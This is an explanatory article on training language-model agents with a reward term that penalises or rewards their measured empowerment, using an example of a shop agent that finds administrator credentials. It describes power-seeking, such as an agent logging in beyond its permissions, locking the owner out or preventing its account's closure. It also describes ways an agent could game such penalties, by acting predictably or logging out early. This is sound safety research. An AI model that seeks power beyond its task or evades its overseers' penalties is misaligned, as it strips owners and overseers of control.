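# Rewarding or penalising empowerment when training language model agents with reinforcement learning

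## Power, empowerment and power-seeking in language model agents

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions determine what happens later. Researchers proposed it in 2005 as a possible all-purpose motivation for animals and robots. It can now be estimated for language model agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or an API. A developer could therefore add empowerment to the reward when training such an agent, which might lead it to gain more power, or subtract it, which might lead it to gain less. The developer could also reward the empowerment of the people the agent works for. The effect of these rewards on the agent's behaviour is an open question, and nobody appears to have published the experiment that would test it most directly.

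Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to correct the price on one product listing and gives it an editor account that can do only that. While looking for the listing, the agent finds the administrator's username and password on another page. It can make the edit with the editor account or log in as administrator first. Both routes correct the price, so a reward that checks only the price would be the same for each. A training signal meant to discourage the login would have to account for both the extra power it gives the agent (to change every other price, export the customers' addresses or delete accounts) and the fact that the job didn't require that power.

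Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) tested a similar case in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They took the shop-administration site from WebArena, a benchmark of sandboxed websites, and switched off the automatic login, so that the agent had to find the credentials on a separate page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA, their estimator of empowerment, gave high values when the agent typed valid credentials and low values when it typed invalid ones, so the rise in empowerment seems measurable. The paper discusses the episode under the heading of power-seeking, but the agent's instructions named the page that held the credentials, and it could not do its tasks without logging in. The same login, with much the same rise in estimated empowerment, would look more like power-seeking if the agent already had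 the access it needed.

### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

Reinforcement learning models an agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, which covers the contents of the shop's database, which page is open and who has logged in. The agent sees only an observation of that state (here, the text of the page) and responds with an action $a_t$, which is a piece of text such as a click command or a string to type. The policy $\pi$ maps what the agent has seen to probabilities over actions. For a language model agent, the policy depends on both the model and the prompt, which can include memories of earlier steps and the reasoning the model writes before it acts. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a whole run.

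The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores what happened. In agent training it is often zero until the end of the run, and then 1 if the task passes its checks. Training looks for a policy with a high expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nobody can try out every policy, so training improves the current one in small steps. A common version of the policy-gradient update works like this. The developer runs the agent many times on the same task and computes how far each run scored above or below the average. The update then makes the actions in the better runs more probable and the actions in the worse runs less probable. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $h_t$ for everything the agent has read and written up to step $t$, and $\hat{A}$ for the run's score minus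 the average. The weights then move in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

averaged over runs.

Suppose six out of ten runs succeed, so that every action in a successful run carries a weight of $+0.4$ and every action in a failed run carries $-0.6$. If the agent logged in as administrator in five of the ten runs, and three of those five succeeded, the weights on the login add up to $3(0.4) - 2(0.6) = 0$, and training leaves the login about as likely as before. If four of the five succeeded, the sum is $+1.0$ and the login becomes more likely. The agent can therefore learn to take power without being rewarded for it directly, as long as administrator access makes success a little easier.

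Many training recipes also penalise the agent for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)$ over the actions the agent takes (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies). It grows when the agent favours text that the reference model would rarely have produced. Developers use it to keep the agent's language coherent and to stop training from settling on a strange trick that scores well. It offers no particular protection against power-seeking, because it discourages any change from the reference model's behaviour. If the reference model used passwords it came across half the time, the penalty would also discourage the agent from unlearning that habit.

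### From control to bits

To put power into a reward, someone has to turn it into a number. Entropy, written $H$, is the uncertainty about an outcome: 2 bits for an even choice among four possibilities, 0 for a certainty. The mutual information between an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state,

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

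Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with an agent in the central cell of a small grid, free to move up, down, left or right. If it picks evenly among the four moves, and each leads reliably to a different cell, then $H(S')$ is 2 bits and $H(S' \mid A)$ is 0, so the action provides 2 bits of information about the next cell. If the cell is walled in, all four moves leave the agent where it was, so $H(S')$ and the mutual information are both 0. If every move instead sends the agent to one of the four neighbouring cells at random, $H(S')$ and $H(S' \mid A)$ are both 2 bits, and the mutual information is again 0 because the next cell doesn't depend on the move.

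In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, turned this into a measure of an agent's situation. They were looking for something common to sugar around a bacterium, social status in a chimpanzee and money in a bank account, and proposed that each means more options. Counting available actions won't do as a measure, since different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They took instead the capacity of the channel that runs from a sequence of $n$ actions to the agent's sensor $n$ steps later:

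$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n_t;\, S_{t+n}).$$

Here $S$ is a sensor reading, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences. A later review, *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), shows that in a world without randomness, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach four such states has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent that can reach only one has 0 bits.

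Klyubin and his co-authors measured empowerment at the agent's sensor, so they counted only effects that the agent perceives. They gave the example of a neuron in your brain that you can fire but only a surgeon can see firing. A language model agent might send any of a thousand different emails to the shop's customers and get back the same one-line confirmation each time. If empowerment is measured at that confirmation, the choice of email contributes 0 bits, however it affects the customers. Song and colleagues define empowerment over the underlying state of the environment for this reason, though their estimator still uses only the text.

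### Potential and effective empowerment

Because of the maximum in the 2005 definition, empowerment depends on where the agent is, not on what it does there. Suppose the agent is back in the open cell and, in 100 moves, goes up 97 times and makes each of the other three moves once. Its behaviour produces about 0.24 bits of mutual information, but its empowerment in the 2005 sense is still 2 bits.

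Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the larger quantity potential empowerment and the smaller one effective empowerment, and credit the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy. Their picture is a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where every trail is open, and stays there. One who maximises effective empowerment sets off down the trails, a different one on different days. Formally, they let a variable $Z$ select one of the agent's ways of behaving (a "skill") and let $S_+$ be a state at a random later time. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a given set of skills achieves from a starting state $s$, and potential empowerment is the best that any set could achieve:

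$$E_{\text{eff}}(s, \pi) = I_{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid s), \qquad E_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, E_{\text{eff}}(s, \pi).$$

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, using the agent's next action instead of a skill. Song and colleagues average the mutual information $I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)$ over the states the agent visits, where $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps ahead.

Potential and effective empowerment can give different training signals. An agent that logs in as administrator and then makes the same edit every time has high potential empowerment but, once logged in, almost no effective empowerment. A penalty on effective empowerment would barely affect this agent after the login, while a penalty on potential empowerment would apply for as long as it stayed logged in. Belikov points out that no policy can raise the capacity of a given state, because the state, the available actions and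 the dynamics of the environment fix it. Training can, however, move the agent towards or away from high-capacity states and change how much of the capacity it uses there.

### Having power, being capable, seeking power

From here on, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether or not the agent uses it. Capability is skill at getting tasks done. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power beyond what the assigned task needs. Each can occur without the other two, but people often confuse them because skilled agents tend to find more options and agents with more options tend to finish more tasks.

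In the ordinary version of WebArena's shop-administration tasks, the agent starts out logged in, with full access to the administrator's panel. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini completed 17 of 182 tasks from that starting point, and that it never managed to log in when the automatic login was removed. The agent therefore had power without much capability and without having sought it. It counts as having power under potential empowerment, which measures what the best way of acting could achieve from its position. Effective empowerment gives some support to the opposing view that an agent too clumsy to use the panel has no real power over the shop.

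A model can be capable without having or seeking much power. For example, a model might be very good at proving hard theorems, but its only action is to return one answer to one reader, who checks it. Its answers change little outside the conversation, and it isn't trying to gain more influence.

Power-seeking that gains no power is hard to train against. An agent with no need for the administrator account might guess at the password forty times and fail every time. It gains nothing and shows no skill, but it is plainly seeking power. An empowerment estimate would barely register this behaviour because every guess returns the same error page, so the guesses carry almost no information about the future. A penalty based on that estimate would therefore penalise agents that succeed in gaining power but mostly miss failed attempts.

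The estimate can also be misleadingly high. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, left the sandbox for outside websites in 43 of its 106 trajectories on WebArena's copy of Reddit, most often for the real Reddit. It did poorly on the tasks, yet its estimated empowerment was comparable to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues attribute this behaviour to confusion between the copy and the original, which would make it neither capability nor power-seeking. They say that high empowerment doesn't by itself mean an agent is seeking power. They also point out that the measure counts one good job offer as fewer options than several bad ones, even though it can be worth more in a negotiation, and that it leaves out influence over what other agents believe.

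### Whose empowerment

Everything so far concerns the agent's own empowerment. The same mathematics applies to the shop owner. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define human empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the states that follow, with the assistant's policy held fixed. The assistant is then part of the channel. With $a_h$ for the person's action and $a_r$ for the assistant's, the person faces the dynamics

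$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r),$$

so a change in how the assistant behaves changes what the person's own actions can achieve.

When an agent gains empowerment over a shop, the shop owner's empowerment can fall or rise. If the agent logs in as administrator and changes the password, it gains empowerment and the owner loses most of theirs. If it uses the same login to repair controls that had stopped working for the owner, both gain empowerment. A penalty on the agent's own empowerment would discourage the repair as well as the password change.

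A person can have high empowerment and still not get what they want. Someone with four buttons that reliably produce four different results has 2 bits of empowerment. If the wiring is scrambled so that each button produces a result that belongs to another, they still have 2 bits, but they get the wrong result every time they follow the labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for a related quantity, the information that outcomes carry about which goal the person was pursuing. They contrast it with a measure from Heitzig and Potham that is based on how well the person can attain their possible goals. This measure is $\log_2 \sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}$, where $C(g)$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they tried, and the exponent $\zeta$ is at least 1, with larger values favouring goals that the person can attain reliably. In the button example, the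 measure is also 2 bits with the original wiring, but it falls to minus infinity when the wiring is scrambled because every $C(g)$ is then 0.

### Three ways to use it in training

A developer could subtract the agent's own empowerment from its reward. In the shop example, logging in as administrator would then lower the agent's reward, and if the penalty were weighted correctly, the agent would log in only when doing so increased its task reward by more than the penalty. But the penalty is the same whether or not the job needs the login, so only the task reward can distinguish the two cases.

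Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment has a much longer history than penalising it, although it seems counterproductive as a safety measure. Salge and colleagues set out the underlying hypothesis that empowerment can motivate an artificial agent without a specific task and help it with many tasks. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents to seek states of high potential empowerment in Crafter, a survival game. The agents learn to make tools and to build houses at night when enemies appear. Song and colleagues suggest using their empowerment estimate as a training objective for language model agents, but warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage metric gaming and unsafe exploration.

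The remaining proposal is to reward only human empowerment, not the agent's own. An agent trained this way would have a reason to log in as administrator when that increased what the owner could do, and a reason not to lock the owner out. It would still have no direct reason to correct the price. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct environments in which an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment chooses an interface that gives the person broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal they might have, over one that would let them achieve every such goal.

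## How an empowerment term enters the training objective

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a training run that puts a language model agent's own estimated empowerment into its reward. Song and colleagues leave this to future work in the last appendix of their paper, presenting it as a way to make agents better. An earlier plan for the same project had the opposite aim. *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, a project page from the winter 2024–25 cohort of the research training programme MATS, lists a phase from May to August headed "Toward disempowered, helpful LLM agents". In that phase, the project would use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output, to make agents seek less power. No results from that phase seem to have appeared.

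Several papers come close to training a language model agent on its own empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a language model on the empowerment of the person it assists. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses an agent's own empowerment as an exploration bonus and adapts EELMA for comparison, but its agents take continuous actions instead of producing text. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) gives language model agents a reward that comes from their own experience instead of the task, but that reward is based on information gain and penalises observations that add nothing to what the agent knows.

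*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) argues that empowerment can't apply directly to language models, because developers train them without environment dynamics. That seems right for a model that answers one prompt and stops, since no later state depends on its answer. The objection is weaker for an agent in a browser, where each click leads to another page, and EELMA already estimates empowerment from records of such runs.

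### The objective

With an empowerment term, the quantity that training tries to increase becomes

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t \mp \lambda\,\hat{E}_t\big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\hat{E}_t$ is the estimated empowerment at step $t$, in bits. The minus sign gives a penalty and the plus sign a bonus. The weight $\lambda$ converts bits into units of task reward. If success earns a reward of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the agent should accept a drop of up to one percentage point in its chance of success to avoid one bit of empowerment (or, with a bonus, to gain one). The last term, which is optional, penalises drift from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit it.

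The closest published objective is in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023), which studies teams of game-playing agents and uses no language models. At every step, the objective subtracts a penalty from the task reward. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the amount by which a teammate could reduce an agent's expected reward by acting against it for one step. It therefore penalises the power that others have over an agent, whereas an empowerment penalty would penalise the agent's own power. In the paper's simplest game, a risky action earns 3 but lets the other player take all of it away, and a safe action earns 2 whatever the other player does. The penalty lowers the value of the risky action to $3 - 3\lambda$ and leaves the safe action at 2, so the agent prefers the safe action once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

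Li and Dennis found the same trade-off when they trained agents. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks work fastest if one of them uses a shared pot, but the other can then ruin the soup with a wrong ingredient. Agents trained on task reward alone scored 104.9, and the power over the two cooks was 217 and 204. With the penalty at $\lambda = 0.25$, the score fell by a tenth to 94.4, and the power fell by about 60%, to 86 and 77. This is decent evidence that a linear power penalty can work as intended in a small world where a simulator can work out what each teammate could have done. It provides little evidence about whether anyone could measure a language model agent's power well enough to get the same result.

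### The administrator login in numbers

In the shop example, suppose the agent can reach 4 distinct outcomes from the editor account it was given, which is 2 bits of potential empowerment, and finishes its task 90% of the time. As administrator it can reach 64 outcomes, or 6 bits, and finishes 95% of the time. For now, the developer applies the penalty once per run, based on the account the agent used. The expected reward is then $0.90 - 2\lambda$ as editor and $0.95 - 6\lambda$ as administrator, so the editor account gives the higher reward once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.05/4 = 0.0125$.

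| | Editor account | Administrator login | Effect of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, login helps a little | $0.90 - 2\lambda$ | $0.95 - 6\lambda$ | Agent stops logging in above $\lambda = 0.0125$ |
| Penalty, task needs the login | $0.10 - 2\lambda$ | $0.95 - 6\lambda$ | Agent stops logging in above $\lambda = 0.2125$ |
| Bonus, login gets in the way | $0.90 + 2\lambda$ | $0.80 + 6\lambda$ | Agent starts logging in above $\lambda = 0.025$ |

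In the first two rows, any $\lambda$ between 0.0125 and 0.2125 makes the agent log in only when the task needs it. Above 0.2125, the penalty also prevents necessary logins, and the agent's success rate falls to 10%. In the bottom row, a bonus of only 0.025 per bit is enough to make the agent give up ten percentage points of success for access it doesn't need.

The gap is wide because the example has only two kinds of task. In general, the agent stops using a login once $\lambda$ exceeds the gain in success divided by the gain in bits. For a login that raises success from 60% to 70%, that threshold is 0.025, and it's debatable whether the task "needs" the login. A more serious problem is that the term doesn't account for permission. Suppose the owner left the editor account unable to issue refunds to stop the agent from issuing them. If a customer asks for a refund and the reward counts completing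 it as success, the numbers could match the second row (10% against 95%), and a well-chosen $\lambda$ would let the agent use the login.

### Scoring states or scoring actions

The figures of 2 and 6 bits are properties of states. A developer who could compute potential empowerment would add up $E_{\text{pot}}(s_t)$ over the states the agent passes through, and Ji and colleagues use this sum to define a policy that maximises potential empowerment. The environment alone determines each state's value, so it works like any other reward.

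Effective empowerment depends on the policy as well, and Song and colleagues define it for single actions as well as for states. An action's score is

$$\mathcal{E}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s_*}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s, a)}{P(s_* \mid s)}\right],$$

which compares the futures that follow this action with the futures that usually follow from this state. This looks like the natural choice for training, because it assigns the bits to the login itself. But it also ties the penalty to the agent's habits. Suppose logging in leads to one page and everything else the agent might do leads to another. If the agent logs in with probability $p$, the login scores $\log_2(1/p)$. That makes 4 bits if it logs in one time in sixteen, 1 bit if it logs in half the time, and 0 bits if it always does.

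Averaged over both options, the penalty is largest at $p = 1/2$ and falls to nothing at either end. Now let the login add 5 points to success, set $\lambda$ to 0.05, and ignore everything after the login. The objective is

$$0.05\,p - 0.05\left[p\log_2\tfrac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\tfrac{1}{1-p}\right],$$

which slopes downward for $p$ below 1/3 and upward above it. An agent that logs in a quarter of the time at the start of training will learn never to log in. An agent that starts out at one half will learn to do it every time, because the most predictable behaviour is also the cheapest. In the second case the penalty has made the power-seeking more reliable.

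This is a special case of a general limit. Belikov writes the mutual information between action and next state in terms of the action's entropy,

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s).$$

The conditional entropy $H(A \mid S', s)$ can't be negative when the actions are discrete, as text is, so $I(A;S' \mid s) \le H(A \mid s)$. The same argument applies to later states. Effective empowerment can therefore never exceed the entropy of the agent's actions, and an agent that always takes the same action in a given state has zero effective empowerment there, even if it has administrator rights.

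An agent doesn't have to be perfectly predictable to avoid most of the penalty. If an administrator agent has 64 options, takes one of them 99% of the time, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others, its action entropy is about 0.14 bits. A penalty on effective empowerment would therefore count at most 0.14 bits, even though the agent's position gives it 6 bits of empowerment. The agent still has all its administrator rights and could use them if it received a different instruction.

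Effective empowerment also depends on what the developer includes in the state. Suppose the owner hands out 64 different jobs and the agent does each one exactly as told. If the state includes the job, effective empowerment is zero, because the job determines the action. Song and colleagues leave the job out, since their estimator takes observations and actions as input but not goals. Measured that way, the same agent can have up to 6 bits of effective empowerment, all of it due to the owner's choice of job. A penalty would then push the agent towards doing the same thing whatever the owner asks for, and only the task reward would counteract that.

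A bonus on effective empowerment has the opposite problem, because the agent can earn it by choosing at random among actions with visibly different results, such as opening one product page after another. Song and colleagues saw something similar without any training. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, small models invented invalid tool calls, received varied error messages and scored high on empowerment.

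Potential empowerment closes the loophole, since the agent's own predictability doesn't affect it, but measuring it requires finding out what the best way of acting could achieve. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use two policies for this. In each episode, the first policy moves the agent somewhere. The second then carries out one of many learned skills, and a classifier predicts from the result which skill it was. The easier the skills are to tell apart, the more empowerment the starting point has, and the first policy receives that empowerment as its reward. For the shop agent, this would mean pausing a run, copying the sandbox, and letting a second agent try many different things from the same page. Ji and colleagues worked with a survival game and simulated physical control, and nobody seems to have built a version for language models.

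They also had to decide which outcomes count. In the survival game Crafter, they measured empowerment over the agent's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because full control over its health would include the ability to make itself ill. A developer who wanted to penalise an agent's power over a shop could similarly count only permissions, money and customer records. The agent could then rearrange product photos without penalty, but the penalty would also miss any power the developer hadn't thought to list.

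### Per step, per run, and the weight update

The examples so far apply the penalty once per run. If the developer instead applies it at every step, as the objective above does, the total penalty grows with the time the agent holds power. Over ten steps, the penalties for the two routes in the first row of the table are $20\lambda$ and $60\lambda$, and the threshold drops from 0.0125 to 0.00125. The threshold for a necessary login also falls in proportion to the number of steps, so a $\lambda$ of 0.05 permits the login in a run of four steps but blocks it in a run of five. A weight tuned on short tasks may therefore be far too strong on long ones. If the term is a bonus, the agent gains reward by taking longer to finish.

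Penalising average empowerment over a run removes the dependence on length, but it lets the agent offset a few high-empowerment steps with many low-empowerment ones. A forty-step run with two steps as administrator averages 2.2 bits, barely above the 2 bits of a run that stays in the editor account. Penalising the highest value in the run avoids both problems, although one bad estimate can then determine the penalty for the whole run.

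How the charge reaches the model's weights depends on the training algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Li and Dennis use, trains a second network to predict the total reward still to come, $V$. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action (how much better it turned out than the network expected) is

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t \mp \lambda\hat{E}_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

When empowerment is penalised, the value function $V$ includes the penalties the agent is expected to receive later. Logging in moves the agent to a state with larger future penalties, so $V$ falls and the login gets a lower advantage, even if the first penalty for it arrives a step later.

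Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training agents. Like the policy-gradient update in the earlier shop example, it takes each run's score $R_i$ minus the group's average, but it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}, \qquad R_i = r_i \mp \lambda\hat{E}_i.$$

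In the earlier case, five of ten runs logged in and four of those succeeded. With task reward alone, the weights on the login added up to $+1.0$ before any division by the standard deviation. The runs average 4 bits of empowerment, and each login run is 2 bits above that average. A penalty therefore lowers the weight on each of the five login runs by $2\lambda$, or $10\lambda$ in total. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this cancels the $+1.0$ and training stops reinforcing the login.

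When every run succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight $\lambda$. Five runs now score $1 - 2\lambda$ and five score $1 - 6\lambda$, so the mean is $1 - 4\lambda$, the standard deviation is $2\lambda$, and the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. Whenever the task reward is the same for every run, the penalty produces advantages of the same size however small the developer makes $\lambda$, so the thresholds in the table no longer hold exactly.

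When every run in a group succeeds, their rewards differ only in the empowerment term, and dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies those differences. This could be quite useful if only some of the runs logged in, since the others show that the task didn't require it. But if no run logged in, the only differences left are errors in the empowerment estimates, and the division makes those as large as real differences would be. A developer could avoid this by skipping the division, or by scaling the task reward and the empowerment term separately before adding them.

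GRPO in this form also gives every step of a run the same advantage. If the agent logs in at step 3 and then makes twenty harmless edits, the penalty makes both the login and the edits less likely. *ProAS* (2026) shows the general problem with task reward. When agents continued 50 times from the same state, they succeeded less often if they had first taken unreasonable actions, but a single score for the whole run doesn't attribute that difference to those actions. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) writes GRPO with a separate advantage for each token and compares a single reward at the end with a denser reward along the way. An empowerment score for each action would fit the denser kind.

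### The estimator has to keep up with the agent

The estimator learns from the agent's recorded runs, but training then changes the agent. For effective empowerment, the correct value changes too. An estimator trained when the agent logged in one time in sixteen will still score the login at 4 bits once the agent logs in every time, even though the correct value is then 0.

In that case the outdated figure is arguably the better one to train on. A frozen estimator applies a fixed penalty for the login, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by becoming predictable. But a frozen estimator has no data on pages that earlier runs never visited, and training will favour whatever pages it wrongly scores in the agent's favour. Developers can either retrain the estimator and accept the entropy loophole or freeze it and accept growing errors. As a compromise, they could retrain it on a mixture of old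 and new runs.

Song and colleagues trained EELMA for about four hours on one A100 graphics processor, so retraining it from scratch after each of 200 weight updates would take about 800 hours. Continuing to train the previous estimator should take far fewer resources, particularly since reinforcement learning produces new runs anyway and collecting runs used most of the resources on WebArena. *Scaling Empowered Agents* describes this kind of joint training, in which the skills and the empowerment-seeking policy improve together.

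A penalty also strains the estimator in a way that a bonus doesn't. Belikov trains a model $q$ to guess which action took the agent from one state to the next, and uses

$$\log q(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

as the reward at each step. The average is a lower bound on effective empowerment, and it falls short by exactly as much as the guesses are worse than they could be. For someone who wants more empowerment this is reassuring, because the true value is at least as high as the estimate. For someone who wants less, a low estimate could mean that the agent has little control or that $q$ can't work out what the agent did. A penalty rewards both equally. The skill-based estimate is a lower bound too, and would miss any power for which no skill has yet emerged.

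Small errors can also make an empowerment estimate negative. Song and colleagues report an average estimate of 0.268 bits when the agent types a valid login and −0.094 bits when it types an invalid one. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is an artefact of the estimator, but a penalty on empowerment would turn it into a small reward for typing an invalid login. Treating negative estimates as zero would prevent this.

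### Setting the weight

Those two averages also show why a weight doesn't carry over from one kind of empowerment to another. They differ by 0.36 bits, whereas the potential empowerment of the two accounts in the example differed by 4 bits. If logging in added only 0.36 bits, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.14, about eleven times the earlier threshold, for the penalty to outweigh a gain of 5 points in success.

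*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that most methods which combine task reward with a reward of the agent's own use a fixed weight, and warns that it may not suit other tasks or later stages of training. The usual alternative in constrained optimisation is to fix the quantity and let the price adjust. The developer picks a budget of $c$ bits, asks for the highest task reward with average empowerment no greater than $c$, and after each update sets

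$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{E} - c)\big),$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the current average and $\eta$ a small step size. While the agent is over budget, power gets more expensive.

Suppose a quarter of the shop's tasks need administrator access and the rest are only slightly easier with it. An agent that logs in only when it has to averages $2 + 4/4 = 3$ bits. With a budget of 3, $\lambda$ can settle anywhere between 0.0125 and 0.2125, and the agent behaves this way. With a budget of 2.5, $\lambda$ rises to 0.2125 and the agent skips half of the logins it needs. With a budget of 4, $\lambda$ falls to 0.0125 and the agent logs in on a third of the tasks that don't require it. The developer no longer has to guess $\lambda$, but does have to know how much power the work requires, which may be just as hard. The budget also applies to the average, so an agent can stay within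 it despite having a great deal of power in one run, if it has very little in many others.

### Total power or excess power

A penalty on total empowerment also applies to the 2 bits that the editor account provides. The agent could avoid that penalty by logging out immediately and doing nothing. In the example, this becomes the better choice when $0.90 - 2\lambda$ drops below 0, at $\lambda = 0.45$. The threshold is lower on harder tasks. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time with the editor account and administrator access isn't available, logging out becomes better at $\lambda = 0.05$.

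*RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case of this with a different penalty, which applies to steps that a program can identify as violations. When training used this penalty without an outcome reward, task success fell to zero with every random seed, a result *RLVP* calls the inaction trap. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and penalising only actions, never omissions. It also recommends adding credit for doing what was required, demonstrations of compliant behaviour and a gradual change in the weights over training.

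The developer can instead charge only for empowerment beyond what the agent would have had anyway,

$$\max\big(0,\ \hat{E}(s_t) - \hat{E}(s_t^{\varnothing})\big),$$

where $s_t^{\varnothing}$ is the state the shop would be in at step $t$ if the agent had done nothing. (Attainable utility preservation, a penalty that researchers have tested in games, makes a similar comparison using a set of other goals in place of bits.) The choice between the two accounts comes out as before, because they still differ by 4 bits. Logging out no longer saves anything, so the agent has no reason to give up.

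However, the baseline depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the owner plans to close the agent's account at noon, the baseline drops to 0 bits at noon, and an agent that prevents the closure is then penalised for every bit it keeps. A safety researcher would want that penalty. But if the site logs out anyone who is idle for ten minutes, the baseline drops to 0 after ten minutes, and the agent is then penalised for ordinary work. Computing the baseline also requires finding out what would have happened. To compute their power term, Li and Dennis needed a simulator they could reset, which is feasible for a sandboxed website but generally not for a live one.

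A baseline could also come from the agent's other runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a language model, describes a penalty of this kind for long outputs. It applies only to tasks on which enough of the sampled runs succeed. The reference length is a chosen percentile of the successful runs' lengths. Outputs can exceed it by some margin without penalty, after which the deduction grows with the excess up to a cap.

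Replacing tokens with bits gives a penalty for using more power than other successful runs on the same task. If the editor account is usually enough, some successful runs will have used 2 bits, and the runs that logged in as administrator will be penalised. If the task needs administrator access, nearly every successful run will have used 6 bits, and none will be penalised. This comes closer than a uniform penalty to separating the power a task needs from power that is merely convenient. But it depends on luck, since a single success from the editor account can lower the reference. It also stops working entirely once the agent always logs in as administrator, because there are no successful runs with less power to compare against.

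### Charging for gains in power

It might seem fairer to charge the agent when it gains power and refund it when it gives power up. The term for each step would then have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi(s) = -\lambda \hat{E}(s)$. But Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a term of this form, which they called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. (The "potential" here is just the function $\Phi$ and has nothing to do with potential empowerment.)

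The reason is that the terms cancel along a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is 0 once the run is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Take $\gamma = 1$. An agent that logs in is penalised $4\lambda$ for going from 2 bits to 6, then receives $6\lambda$ when the run ends and its power drops to zero, for a total of $+2\lambda$. An agent that stays in the editor account has no penalty and receives $2\lambda$ at the end. Every policy gains the same $2\lambda$, so the term doesn't change which policy is best, even if that policy seeks power. With GRPO and one score per run, the term has no effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes anything that all the runs share.

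The theorem is about the best policy, which training may never reach. With PPO, a shaping term can still change what the agent learns first, so a developer could use an empowerment bonus in this form to encourage exploration without giving the finished agent a new reason to hold power. If the developer penalises empowerment instead and doesn't set $\Phi$ to 0 at the end of the episode, the cancellation leaves a penalty for the power the agent holds in its last state, which the agent can avoid by logging out just before it finishes.

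The penalty does change the best policy if the developer doesn't return it when estimated empowerment falls. The developer then subtracts $\lambda\max(0, \hat{E}(s') - \hat{E}(s))$ from the reward, the login is penalised by $4\lambda$ once, and the thresholds in the table hold for runs of any length. But the agent now has a reason to keep the administrator account, because keeping it brings no further penalty, while giving it up and logging in again later would bring another. Li and Dennis encountered a related problem, which is that agents have no incentive to limit power once something has gone wrong if the penalty is based only on the start of the game. They therefore apply their penalty in every state and start training runs from random states. For the shop agent, that would mean penalising power held as well as power gained, and starting some runs with the agent already logged in as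 administrator.

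## What the theorems show about power and reward

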